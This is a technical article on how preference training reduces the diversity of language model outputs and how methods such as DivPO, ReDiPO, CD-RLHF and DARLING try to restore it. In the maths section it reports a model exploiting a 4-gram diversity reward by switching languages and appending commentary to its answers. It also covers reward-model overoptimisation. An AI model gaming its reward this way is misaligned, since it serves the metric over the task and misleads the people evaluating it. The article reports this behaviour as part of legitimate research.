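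All six accuracies are exact multiples of 1/256, which suggests that they were measured on 256 preference pairs and have a standard error of about three percentage points. If so, ordinary DPO and Jensen–Shannon differ by a single pair, and the order of the three α-divergences could easily be chance. The 13-point gap between reverse and forward KL is too large to attribute to chance.

Accuracy in DPO experiments usually means the share of pairs in which the trained model ranks the preferred answer higher. If that is the measure here, guessing would score 50%, and the forward KL model had learned very little about preferences. Its output may be more varied only because training changed the model little. A higher β or a shorter run of ordinary DPO might give the same combination of accuracy and diversity. Showing that another divergence gives a better trade-off between the two would require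 training at several values of β for each divergence and comparing diversity at equal accuracy.

### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the language model, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It does not change the language model's weights. A higher N raises the reward but takes more computation for each answer the user sees.

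The method still narrows the output because it favours high-scoring answers. In the four-answer example, best-of-2 has a mean reward of 0.83 and an effective number of 3.0, which puts it almost exactly on the curve. Best-of-4 has a higher mean reward of 0.92 but a lower effective number of 1.9, and best-of-16 returns the top answer 99% of the time.

With realistic texts, best-of-N can reduce diversity only by a limited factor. Suppose a model has a very large number of equally likely answers, all with different rewards. Best-of-N divides the effective number of answers by N²/(2N − 1), which is about 8 for N = 16, so a million possible summaries would still leave the equivalent of about 121,000. RLHF with a small β has no such limit and can reduce the million to one.

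On Reddit summaries, Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model beat RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. By EAD and embedding distance, best-of-16 was about as diverse across prompts as the SFT model, or more so. They therefore argue that the reward model can't be the only cause of the drop in diversity under RLHF. However, their chart of per-prompt diversity, which RLHF affected most, compares only SFT and RLHF. On general instructions, RLHF beat best-of-16.

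Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a possible reason for the strength of best-of-N. They prove that the optimal policy's gain in reward is

gain = β · [KL(π*, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π*)].

At β = 0.1 in the four-answer example, the two divergences are 0.93 and 1.76. Their sum times β is 0.27, which equals the rise in mean reward from 0.70 to 0.97.

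The gain can also be estimated without training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues sample answers from the starting model, weight each one by exp(r/β) and compute the weighted average reward. Repeating this for many values of β gives the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. On a safety task and on Reddit summaries, best-of-N came close to this limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

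The comparison covers only moderate departures from the starting model, because with n samples per prompt the estimated divergence cannot exceed log n. The limit also applies to KL divergence, not diversity. The two correspond exactly when the reference model is uniform, as in the four-answer example, but otherwise a policy can move away from its reference model by becoming more varied. Still, the result suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning moves a model further than necessary to achieve the reward, and some of the lost diversity may be avoidable.

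### Why reward is not quality

A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, and optimising against it favours outputs that it scores too highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but the gold score rose only at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

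Adding one bad answer to the four-answer example is enough to produce the same pattern. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless fifth answer a probability of 0.1%, and the reward model gives it a reward of 1.5. The other four rewards are accurate.

| β | Mean reward-model score | Mean real quality | Share of the worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2% |
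| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 1.49 | 0.01 | 99% |

At β = 0.1 the effective number of answers is 2.2, compared with 1.3 without the fifth answer. The model looks more diverse because it gives a worthless answer a third of the time.

Best-of-N can lead to the same error, but a small N makes it less likely. The fifth answer appears in only 1.6% of sets of 16 samples, but in 63% of sets of 1,000.

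Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising an imperfect one grows as the errors get larger and as β gets smaller. They also show that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/√n. But averaging can only remove errors that differ between reward models. If all the human raters prefer typical text, every reward model trained on their ratings will share that bias.

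A reward model scores each answer separately, so even a perfect one would not detect that all answers are alike. Ten copies of a story that scores 0.9 have the same average as ten different stories that each score 0.9. Pan and colleagues prove that if good answers earn 1 and bad ones 0, policy gradient (the basic method of reinforcement learning for language models) optimises only the total probability of good answers. A model that always repeats one good answer therefore gets the highest possible score.

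GPT-4's win rates have the same limitation when GPT-4 compares answers one pair at a time, because a judge has to see several answers together to detect that they are similar.

### Counting only the good answers

If reward doesn't measure diversity and diversity scores don't measure quality, a natural remedy is to measure diversity only among acceptable answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effective semantic diversity in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* and find that preference optimisation can raise it.

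For programs, they adapted 108 programming-contest problems into open-ended prompts that described the input but not what the program should compute. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all test inputs. For stories, they used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge quality and similarity. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

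The table compares SFT models with preference-tuned models, which include those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The figures are effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. A positive number means the preference-tuned models scored higher.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
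|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.97 | 2.36 |
| Variety of wording (EAD, n = 4) | −0.83 | 1.48 |
| Variety of content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.77 | 1.54 |

Preference-tuned models used less varied wording in programs but more varied wording in stories. The abstract of a workshop version by Shypula and colleagues mentions only the decrease in programs. In both tasks, variety of content fell when measured without regard to quality and rose when quality was included.

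The rise comes from producing more good answers, not from greater variety among them. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, those from the preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from the SFT models. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. Three of the first model's programs work, and all three are different. Twenty of the second model's programs work, and they fall into seven kinds. The second model's working programs are more repetitive, but the user gets seven kinds of working program instead of three.

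The scores used in the comparison measure useful ideas less directly. For programs, the printed formula compares all pairs and treats two programs as different if one works and the other doesn't. A set of 32 programs with three that work and do different things scores 0.18, while a set of 32 with 20 that work and all do the same thing scores 0.48. If the code follows the formula, part of the measured gain may reflect only the larger number of working programs. Shypula and colleagues also define a simpler score, the number of distinct working programs divided by 32, which would give these sets 0.09 and 0.03. They chose the pairwise score because the count is hard to compare between groups of different sizes.

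The story score multiplies the quality of two stories, each between 0 and 1, by how different the stories are. Two stories of quality 0.5 with a difference of 0.8 score 0.20, while two of quality 0.8 with a difference of 0.4 score 0.26. So a large enough gain in quality can outweigh halving the variety, and the result depends on how the judge's ratings translate into numbers.

For programs, the evidence is also stronger for reinforcement learning than for DPO. The effect size for effective diversity was 2.49 for reinforcement learning and a statistically insignificant 0.39 for DPO. The reinforcement learning models scored higher in all nine comparisons, but these cover only three trained models with three prompt formats each. All three models are from the Tulu 3 family and had also been through DPO.

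Which model is better can depend on how many samples a user draws. Suppose the second model can write only eight distinct working programs. After 1,000 samples it would still have at most eight, while the first model would have about 94 if its working programs never repeated. Shypula and colleagues used a fixed sample size of 32 and acknowledge that some kinds of model may run out of new programs sooner than others.

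### Where narrowing is harmless and where it is costly

Losing diversity does no harm when a question has one correct answer and the model gives it, or when the lost variety was mostly mistakes, as on HumanEval.

Low diversity becomes a disadvantage when a system tries a problem several times. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt, and another always repeats its first answer, which is right for 40% of problems. The second model does better on a single attempt, but after ten attempts the first has solved about 97% of the problems and the second still only 40%. The first model's advantage depends on having some way to recognise a correct answer, such as a program that checks it.

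Agreement between samples also becomes a less reliable sign of confidence. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) notes that models trained with RLHF or DPO tend to be highly confident whether or not they are right. Ten identical answers from such a model may show little more than its tendency to repeat itself.

For fiction and brainstorming, how much the lost diversity matters depends on how many answers people need. Someone who wants one good story may be better off with a preference-tuned model, and results from Shypula and colleagues suggest that this can still be true for 32 stories. Someone who wants thousands of different plots, or a large, varied set of training examples, has more reason to worry about repetition. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT models may be preferable for story writing and for red-teaming, where testers look for many different ways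 to make a model misbehave.

On contested questions, training can make a model give the most popular answer almost every time, even if a large minority disagrees with it. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy turns a 60/40 split in preferences into a 98/2 split in its answers, so a user who asks ten times has only about a one in six chance of seeing the minority's answer at least once.

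## Can diversity be regained without losing quality?

Several training methods make a model's answers more varied with little or no measured loss of quality. They change the pairs a model learns from, the reward it receives, or what it writes before the answer. Some mainly vary the wording, while others also vary the meaning, so the choice of diversity measure strongly affects which method looks best.

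### Choosing different training pairs

DPO learns only from pairs of answers, so developers can change its effect by choosing different pairs. A common practice is to sample several answers to a prompt, then prefer the one with the highest reward and reject the one with the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, propose a method called DivPO that also considers how rare each answer is:

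1. Sample a pool of answers from the model and score each one with a reward model.
2. Form a group of good answers, whose scores fall in the top ρ percent of the range between the lowest and highest score, and a group of bad answers from the bottom ρ percent.
3. Prefer the rarest of the good answers and reject the most common of the bad ones.
4. Train on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, any answer that scores at least 7 can be preferred. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. Rarity can be measured by how low the answer's probability is under the model, by how infrequent its words are in the pool, or by another language model's judgment.

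Lanchantin and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single prompt, which asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. They sampled 10,000 outputs and divided the number of different entries by the number of correctly formatted outputs. This ratio is distinct-1 with each entry treated as one token. The table averages the ratio over the three kinds of entry, and its last column multiplies that average by the number of correctly formatted outputs. "Online" means the model generated new pairs throughout training.

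| Model | Share of different entries | Valid outputs | Different entries, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 1,100 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 2,030 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 850 |
| DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% | 4,440 |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% | 5,400 |

The paper's abstract describes the gain over online DPO as "45.6% more diverse", but this is a difference in percentage points. Online DivPO produced more than six times as many different entries as online DPO. The average reward was about the same for all five models.

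The shares also favor the starting model, because fewer than half of its outputs were valid and a smaller pool tends to score higher. Ordinary DPO lowered the share from 24.1% to 20.4% but produced nearly twice as many different entries as the starting model, so the lower share is weak evidence of a loss of diversity. The evidence is clearer for online DPO, which produced fewer different entries than the starting model from more than twice as many valid outputs.

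In a second test, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title. Across 16 answers per title, DivPO with ρ = 30% used 74.6% more different words than DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's answers contained 31 different words and DivPO's contained 58, with the same average reward. Every scored answer had five words, so the increase in different words did not come from longer answers.

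The advantage was much smaller in full stories. When the untrained Llama model turned each list into a one-paragraph story, the stories from DivPO lists contained 814 different words per title, 15% more than the 708 from DPO lists, with a reward about 2% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues also report entropy and compression scores, but none of their measures compares the stories' meaning.

### Pairs of equal length

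As mentioned earlier, Deshpande and colleagues found that their version of DivPO preferred much shorter stories. Their own method, *Diverse, not Short*, gets its pairs from two drafts by the same model. The model first writes a five-sentence story containing three given words. A second prompt asks it to redraft the story under constraints that discourage repetition. The second draft becomes the preferred answer and the first becomes the rejected one, provided that the second:

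- has a higher reward than the first, and at least the median reward of all first drafts;
- has higher entropy, which here reflects how unlikely the model was to produce the text;
- differs from the first by no more than five words in length.

Deshpande and colleagues generated 200,000 pairs with each of two models, Llama-8B and Olmo-7B, then trained each model on the 3,000 of its own pairs with the largest entropy gain. They also trained Olmo-13B on the pairs from Olmo-7B.

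The gains on new stories were small. For Llama-8B, an n-gram diversity score rose from 2.86 to 2.96, while the reward fell from 0.145 to 0.141. The paper's text reports a rise in this reward, but its table shows a drop. For the two Olmo models, both scores rose slightly. Each comparison uses only 70 stories per model, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

A score based on distances between word embeddings also rose for all three models, from 0.852 to 0.858 for Llama-8B. However, this score favours longer texts, and the paper notes that training made the models write more, even though the paired training stories had nearly equal lengths. Matching those lengths removes one incentive to write short answers but doesn't keep output length constant, so comparing the outputs still requires a separate length control. Deshpande and colleagues therefore also report diversity deciles.

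### Bringing back answers from the base model

DivPO can only choose among answers that the aligned model already produces. If those answers all describe the same thing, no method of choosing preference pairs can teach the model to write about anything else. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for an underground world, and all ten answers described a translucent child spirit.

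Their method, ReDiPO, takes ideas from the base model:

1. Sample 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruction-tuned model.
2. Ask the instruction-tuned model to rewrite each base-model answer in its own style while keeping the subject.
3. Remove answers that an AI judge considers unsafe or that a reward model scores well below the instruction-tuned model's average.
4. Give each remaining answer a diversity score of 1 minus its embedding similarity to the most similar other answer.
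5. Pair answers with similar rewards, and prefer the one with the higher diversity score.
6. Keep the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in diversity, and train the instruction-tuned model on them with ordinary DPO.

The fifth step separates diversity from quality. DPO still trains on a preferred and a rejected answer, but they are roughly equal in quality and differ mainly in how much diversity each adds to the pool.

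Samuel and colleagues trained three models on 5,535 open-ended prompts. They measured diversity with NoveltyBench's distinct_k, the number of different answers among k samples:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

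ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the diversity gap between the instruction-tuned and base models. Closing the whole gap would not be sensible, because some of the base models' variety comes from answers that ignore the request. On IFEval, the base models followed 9% to 35% of the instructions, compared with 74% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models.

Quality held up in most tests. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, ReDiPO lowered Qwen's score from 7.45 to 7.04 and slightly raised the other two models' scores. The models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests. The main exception was Llama's accuracy on IFEval, which fell from 74.3% to 68.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the intervals in the paper don't include the variation between runs.

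DivPO's failure to raise the count doesn't contradict its original results. Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested it on the same narrow task and counted words, whereas Samuel and colleagues used general prompts and counted different answers. DivPO prevented most of the loss of diversity that DPO caused in Llama. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with the same starting model. DivPO reduced the count from 5.28 to 4.34, while quality-only reinforcement learning reduced it to 2.08. On general prompts, DivPO therefore seems to limit new losses without restoring the diversity that earlier training removed.

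A high count of different answers can also hide a large loss of quality. DDPO, a method for creative writing, gives more weight to training pairs whose preferred answer is unusual. When Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on prompts from DDPO's training data, DDPO produced 6.83 different answers and ReDiPO 5.88. But DDPO scored 5.29 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.38 for ReDiPO, and complied with 29.6% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5%.

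### A bonus for unfamiliar text

Another option is to add diversity to the reward used in reinforcement learning. CD-RLHF, a method from Sun and colleagues, borrows the idea of curiosity from game-playing programs that receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. As the language model writes, a small second network predicts how the next token will change the model's internal representation of the text. The bonus grows with the network's prediction error, but tokens that were already the model's first choice get no bonus.

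The second network keeps learning during training, so a continuation that occurs often becomes predictable and loses its bonus. The model therefore can't keep earning the bonus by repeating the same odd phrase.

On summaries of Reddit posts, CD-RLHF produced more diverse outputs than ordinary RLHF in all four models, with an equal or higher reward. It restored diversity of wording much more than diversity of meaning, regaining between 13% and 55% of the EAD that RLHF had removed but only 6% to 18% of the lost embedding distance. In Gemma-2B, which regained the largest share of embedding distance, the distance was 0.46 after SFT, 0.30 after RLHF and 0.33 after CD-RLHF.

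The contrast is sharper on general instructions. CD-RLHF gave three of the four models a higher distinct-n than their SFT versions, but by embedding distance all four were still less varied than after SFT. The bonus depends on how surprising each token is, and a model can choose surprising words while repeating the same point, which probably explains much of the difference.

Even a direct reward for differences in meaning may not help. Sun and colleagues also tested a method from Hong and colleagues (2024) that adds Self-BLEU and embedding similarity to the reward. On the Reddit summaries, three of the four models produced answers that were more similar in meaning than after ordinary RLHF.

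### What happens when n-grams become the target

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared an n-gram reward with a semantic one directly. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers per prompt and uses a classifier to decide which of them are equivalent. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its final reward is

reward = quality × diversity.

Suppose six of the eight answers express the same idea and the other two are each unique. Each of the six has a diversity of 2/7, and each unique answer has a diversity of 1. If the common answers have a quality of 0.9 and the unique ones 0.6, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 0.26 and 0.6, so training favours the unique answers. A unique but nonsensical answer with a quality of 0.1 would get a reward of only 0.1. Adding the two scores instead could let a high diversity score outweigh poor quality.

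For the n-gram version, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier with the share of an answer's 4-grams that appear in none of the other answers. This measure is close to distinct-4 but scores each answer separately.

They also removed a step from GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. Standard GRPO divides the differences in reward within each group of answers by their standard deviation, which magnifies trivial differences when all the answers score about the same. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started with 5.28 different answers out of ten and a distinct-4 of 93.9%:

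| Reward | Different answers, standard GRPO | Distinct-4, standard GRPO | Different answers, step removed | Distinct-4, step removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 2.79 | 93.9% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × semantic diversity | 3.35 | 94.9% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

Training on the 4-gram reward raised distinct-4 above its starting value, but the model still lost about a third of its different answers. A developer who used distinct-4 as both the target and the test would have concluded that diversity had improved. Distinct-4 was also misleading when it was not the target. It rose slightly under quality-only training, which cut the number of different answers by more than half.

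The 4-gram reward was better than no diversity reward, since it raised the count from 2.28 to 3.59. It also did no obvious harm to quality on ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate was 52.6% for quality only, 53.8% with the 4-gram reward and 55.2% with DARLING. (The paper's main comparison gives quality-only training 48.7%, but more than half of DARLING's lead over that figure comes from removing the GRPO step.)

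On competition maths, the model exploited the 4-gram reward. It sometimes switched to another language, or added comments after the final answer about what it had found difficult and what it had learned. Such comments raise the reward because they contain many new 4-grams. For example, a solution with 200 4-grams, 50 of them new, has a diversity of 0.25. Adding 100 new 4-grams of commentary raises this to 150/300 = 0.5 without changing the solution.

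The maths results also show whether the added variety is useful, because a program checks the answers. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how often one attempt was correct and how often at least one of 128 attempts was:

| Reward | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Quality only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 22.5% | 54.5% |
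| Quality × semantic diversity | 26.9% | 61.0% |

With the semantic reward, the model solved more problems than with quality-only training, both on the first attempt and over many attempts. The 14-billion-parameter version gained 1.9 points with one attempt and 10.2 points with 128 attempts. Three of the four test sets have only 30 problems, so a single problem changes their scores by more than three points, but both models improved.

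A semantic reward has weaknesses too. DARLING's classifier agreed with human judgements only 78% of the time, and the classifier that scored the finished models was trained on the same human labels. Both classifiers may therefore make the same errors, which training can exploit. The paper's examples hint at this. Asked to name, without explanation, the first shop to check for a leather wallet, the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers but added long explanations despite the instruction. Two of the answers named the same shop for different reasons, which Li, Zhang and colleagues count as a meaningful difference.

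*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) tested DARLING separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a different judge of diversity, GPT-4o. It reports that reward and diversity generally rose together. It also found that ordinary preference training did not collapse this kind of diversity and sometimes increased it, so the large loss under quality-only GRPO is not inevitable.

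### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy because it requires no training, but it affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. If a higher temperature creates a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each token, a 300-token answer has only a 5% chance of containing none. In the persona test, Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising Llama's temperature sharply reduced quality. When Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature between 0.2 and 1.2, DARLING still gave a better combination of reward and diversity than either the original model or quality-only training.

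A different approach is to apply something like temperature to whole answers during training. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty into its two parts:

KL(π, π_ref) = cross-entropy(π, π_ref) − entropy(π).

The cross-entropy term discourages answers that the reference model finds unlikely, while the entropy term encourages variety. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. If entropy has its own weight α, the optimal policy becomes

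π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α).

This is the ordinary optimal policy with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α, which is equivalent to sampling that policy at a whole-answer temperature of α/β. In the earlier example, ordinary training at β = 0.1 turned a 60/40 split in preferences into 98/2. Raising α to 1 restores the 60/40 split.

Flattening the distribution also makes bad answers more likely. With α/β = 10, an answer that was a million times less likely than the best one becomes only about four times less likely. Since there are far more bad texts than good ones, α can't be much larger than β without hurting quality, unless the reward model scores nonsense extremely low.

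### Planning an answer before writing it

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* presents a method meant to keep the base model's range of subjects while changing how the model writes about them. During pretraining, each document begins with a short description of its contents, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "ACTION: departure", so the model learns to write a description first and then a text that fits it.

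Supervised fine-tuning uses the same format but computes the loss only on the answer. The model learns to answer well for a given plan without learning to copy the narrow range of plans in the fine-tuning data. When a user sends a prompt, the model samples a plan and then writes the answer. This only partly protects the diversity of plans, because training on answers changes weights that the model also uses to write plans.

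The paper measured diversity as the entropy of labels that an AI judge gave each story for genre, location, main character and five other attributes. The annotated model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between a model trained with standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the base model. The paper also reports a better balance of diversity and quality than with standard SFT.

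These results concern supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the range of plans would survive later preference optimisation. A reward model that scores certain subjects higher could still narrow that range. The method also has to start in pretraining, so anyone who has only a finished model can't use it.

### Asking for several answers at once

A user who can't retrain a model can change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose as a remedy for typicality bias, the user asks the model to list several answers with their probabilities. Asking for five jokes instead of one, for example, makes the model go beyond the joke it could otherwise repeat every time. The user can then pick one answer at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. The model generates these probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer.

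*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested a related prompt that asked for several varied stories in one reply but not for their probabilities, and another that asked the model to brainstorm ideas first. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, asking for several stories raised diversity more than the other prompts did, but the instruction-tuned models remained much less diverse than their base versions. Samuel and colleagues also found that asking for diverse output raised diversity much less than ReDiPO did.

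Asking for five stories when only one is needed means generating four extra stories every time. The stories in one reply are also not independent samples, because each is conditioned on the earlier ones. A fair comparison with ordinary sampling would draw one story from each of many lists.

### How the training methods compare

| Method | Gain in diversity | Quality check | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
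| DivPO | 74.6% more different words than DPO in five-word answers | Reward 6.4% lower | Sampling a large pool for each prompt |
| *Diverse, not Short* | Small rises in n-gram and embedding scores | Reward lower for one of three models | Two drafts per story, then filtering |
| ReDiPO | 55–72% of the gap in different answers closed | IFEval about 6 points lower for one of three models | Base-model answers, rewriting and two kinds of scoring |
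| CD-RLHF | On summaries, 13–55% of lost EAD and 6–18% of lost embedding distance regained | Reward equal or higher on summaries | A small prediction network during training |
| DARLING | 5.49 different answers, compared with 2.28 for quality only | Win rate 2.6 points higher; more maths problems solved | A classifier that compares every group of answers |
| Annotations | 85% of the gap in story attributes closed | Better balance reported than with SFT | Descriptions for the pretraining documents |

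The percentages come from different tests and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only DivPO's original gains were measured entirely with scores that ignore meaning, and later tests with a semantic measure did not reproduce them on general prompts. CD-RLHF's gains appear on both lexical and semantic measures but are mostly lexical. ReDiPO and DARLING have the best evidence for models that have already been post-trained, because they increased the number of different answers and passed separate quality tests.

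Even these measures can miss similarities that a reader would notice. Ten stories with different characters, settings and plots might all open with a description of the weather and move from grief to quiet hope. A classifier that compares stories in pairs could reasonably label them all as different. The annotation paper's labels include narrative structure, but a one-word label can't capture much of how a story unfolds.

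### Is the variety gone, or only absent by default?

A better prompt might be enough to restore diversity if post-training only stopped the model from giving less common answers by default, but if it erased those answers, only new training could bring them back. Both possibilities appear in the subtitle of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), as "default collapse" and "the loss of in-context steerability", where steerability means how far instructions or examples in the prompt can move a model away from its usual answer.

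Prompting can test whether mode collapse affects only a model's default output or its steerability as well. Suppose a model asked for a random animal says "quokka" nearly every time. If it readily names other animals when told to avoid quokkas or shown a varied list of examples, only its default has collapsed. If it still returns to quokkas, it has also lost steerability.

ReDiPO provides some evidence that much of the variety survives alignment. Instruction-tuned models could rewrite base models' ideas in their own style, and in a small human check they kept the subject at least partly in 70% to 93% of cases. They could therefore still write about subjects they rarely produced on their own. DARLING restored variety without base-model text, but its reinforcement learning may have taught the model new behaviors as well as recovering old ones. In *Diverse, not Short*, second drafts were more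 diverse on average than first drafts, with only the prompt changed.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the apparent loss of diversity does not remove useful information. According to its analysis, alignment removes irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer answers that combine points from several base-model answers. If a base model gives one cause of a war in each of five answers and an aligned model gives all five causes every time, the aligned model has lower per-prompt diversity, but a reader who sees only one answer learns more from it.

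That explanation suits questions whose answers can be combined, but not a request for one random number, car or story, where a longer answer can't replace the missing alternatives. Prompts also recovered only part of the variety in stories, and the shortfall usually grew with model size. The larger base models wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones, but their instruction-tuned versions, when asked directly for a story, wrote less varied ones.
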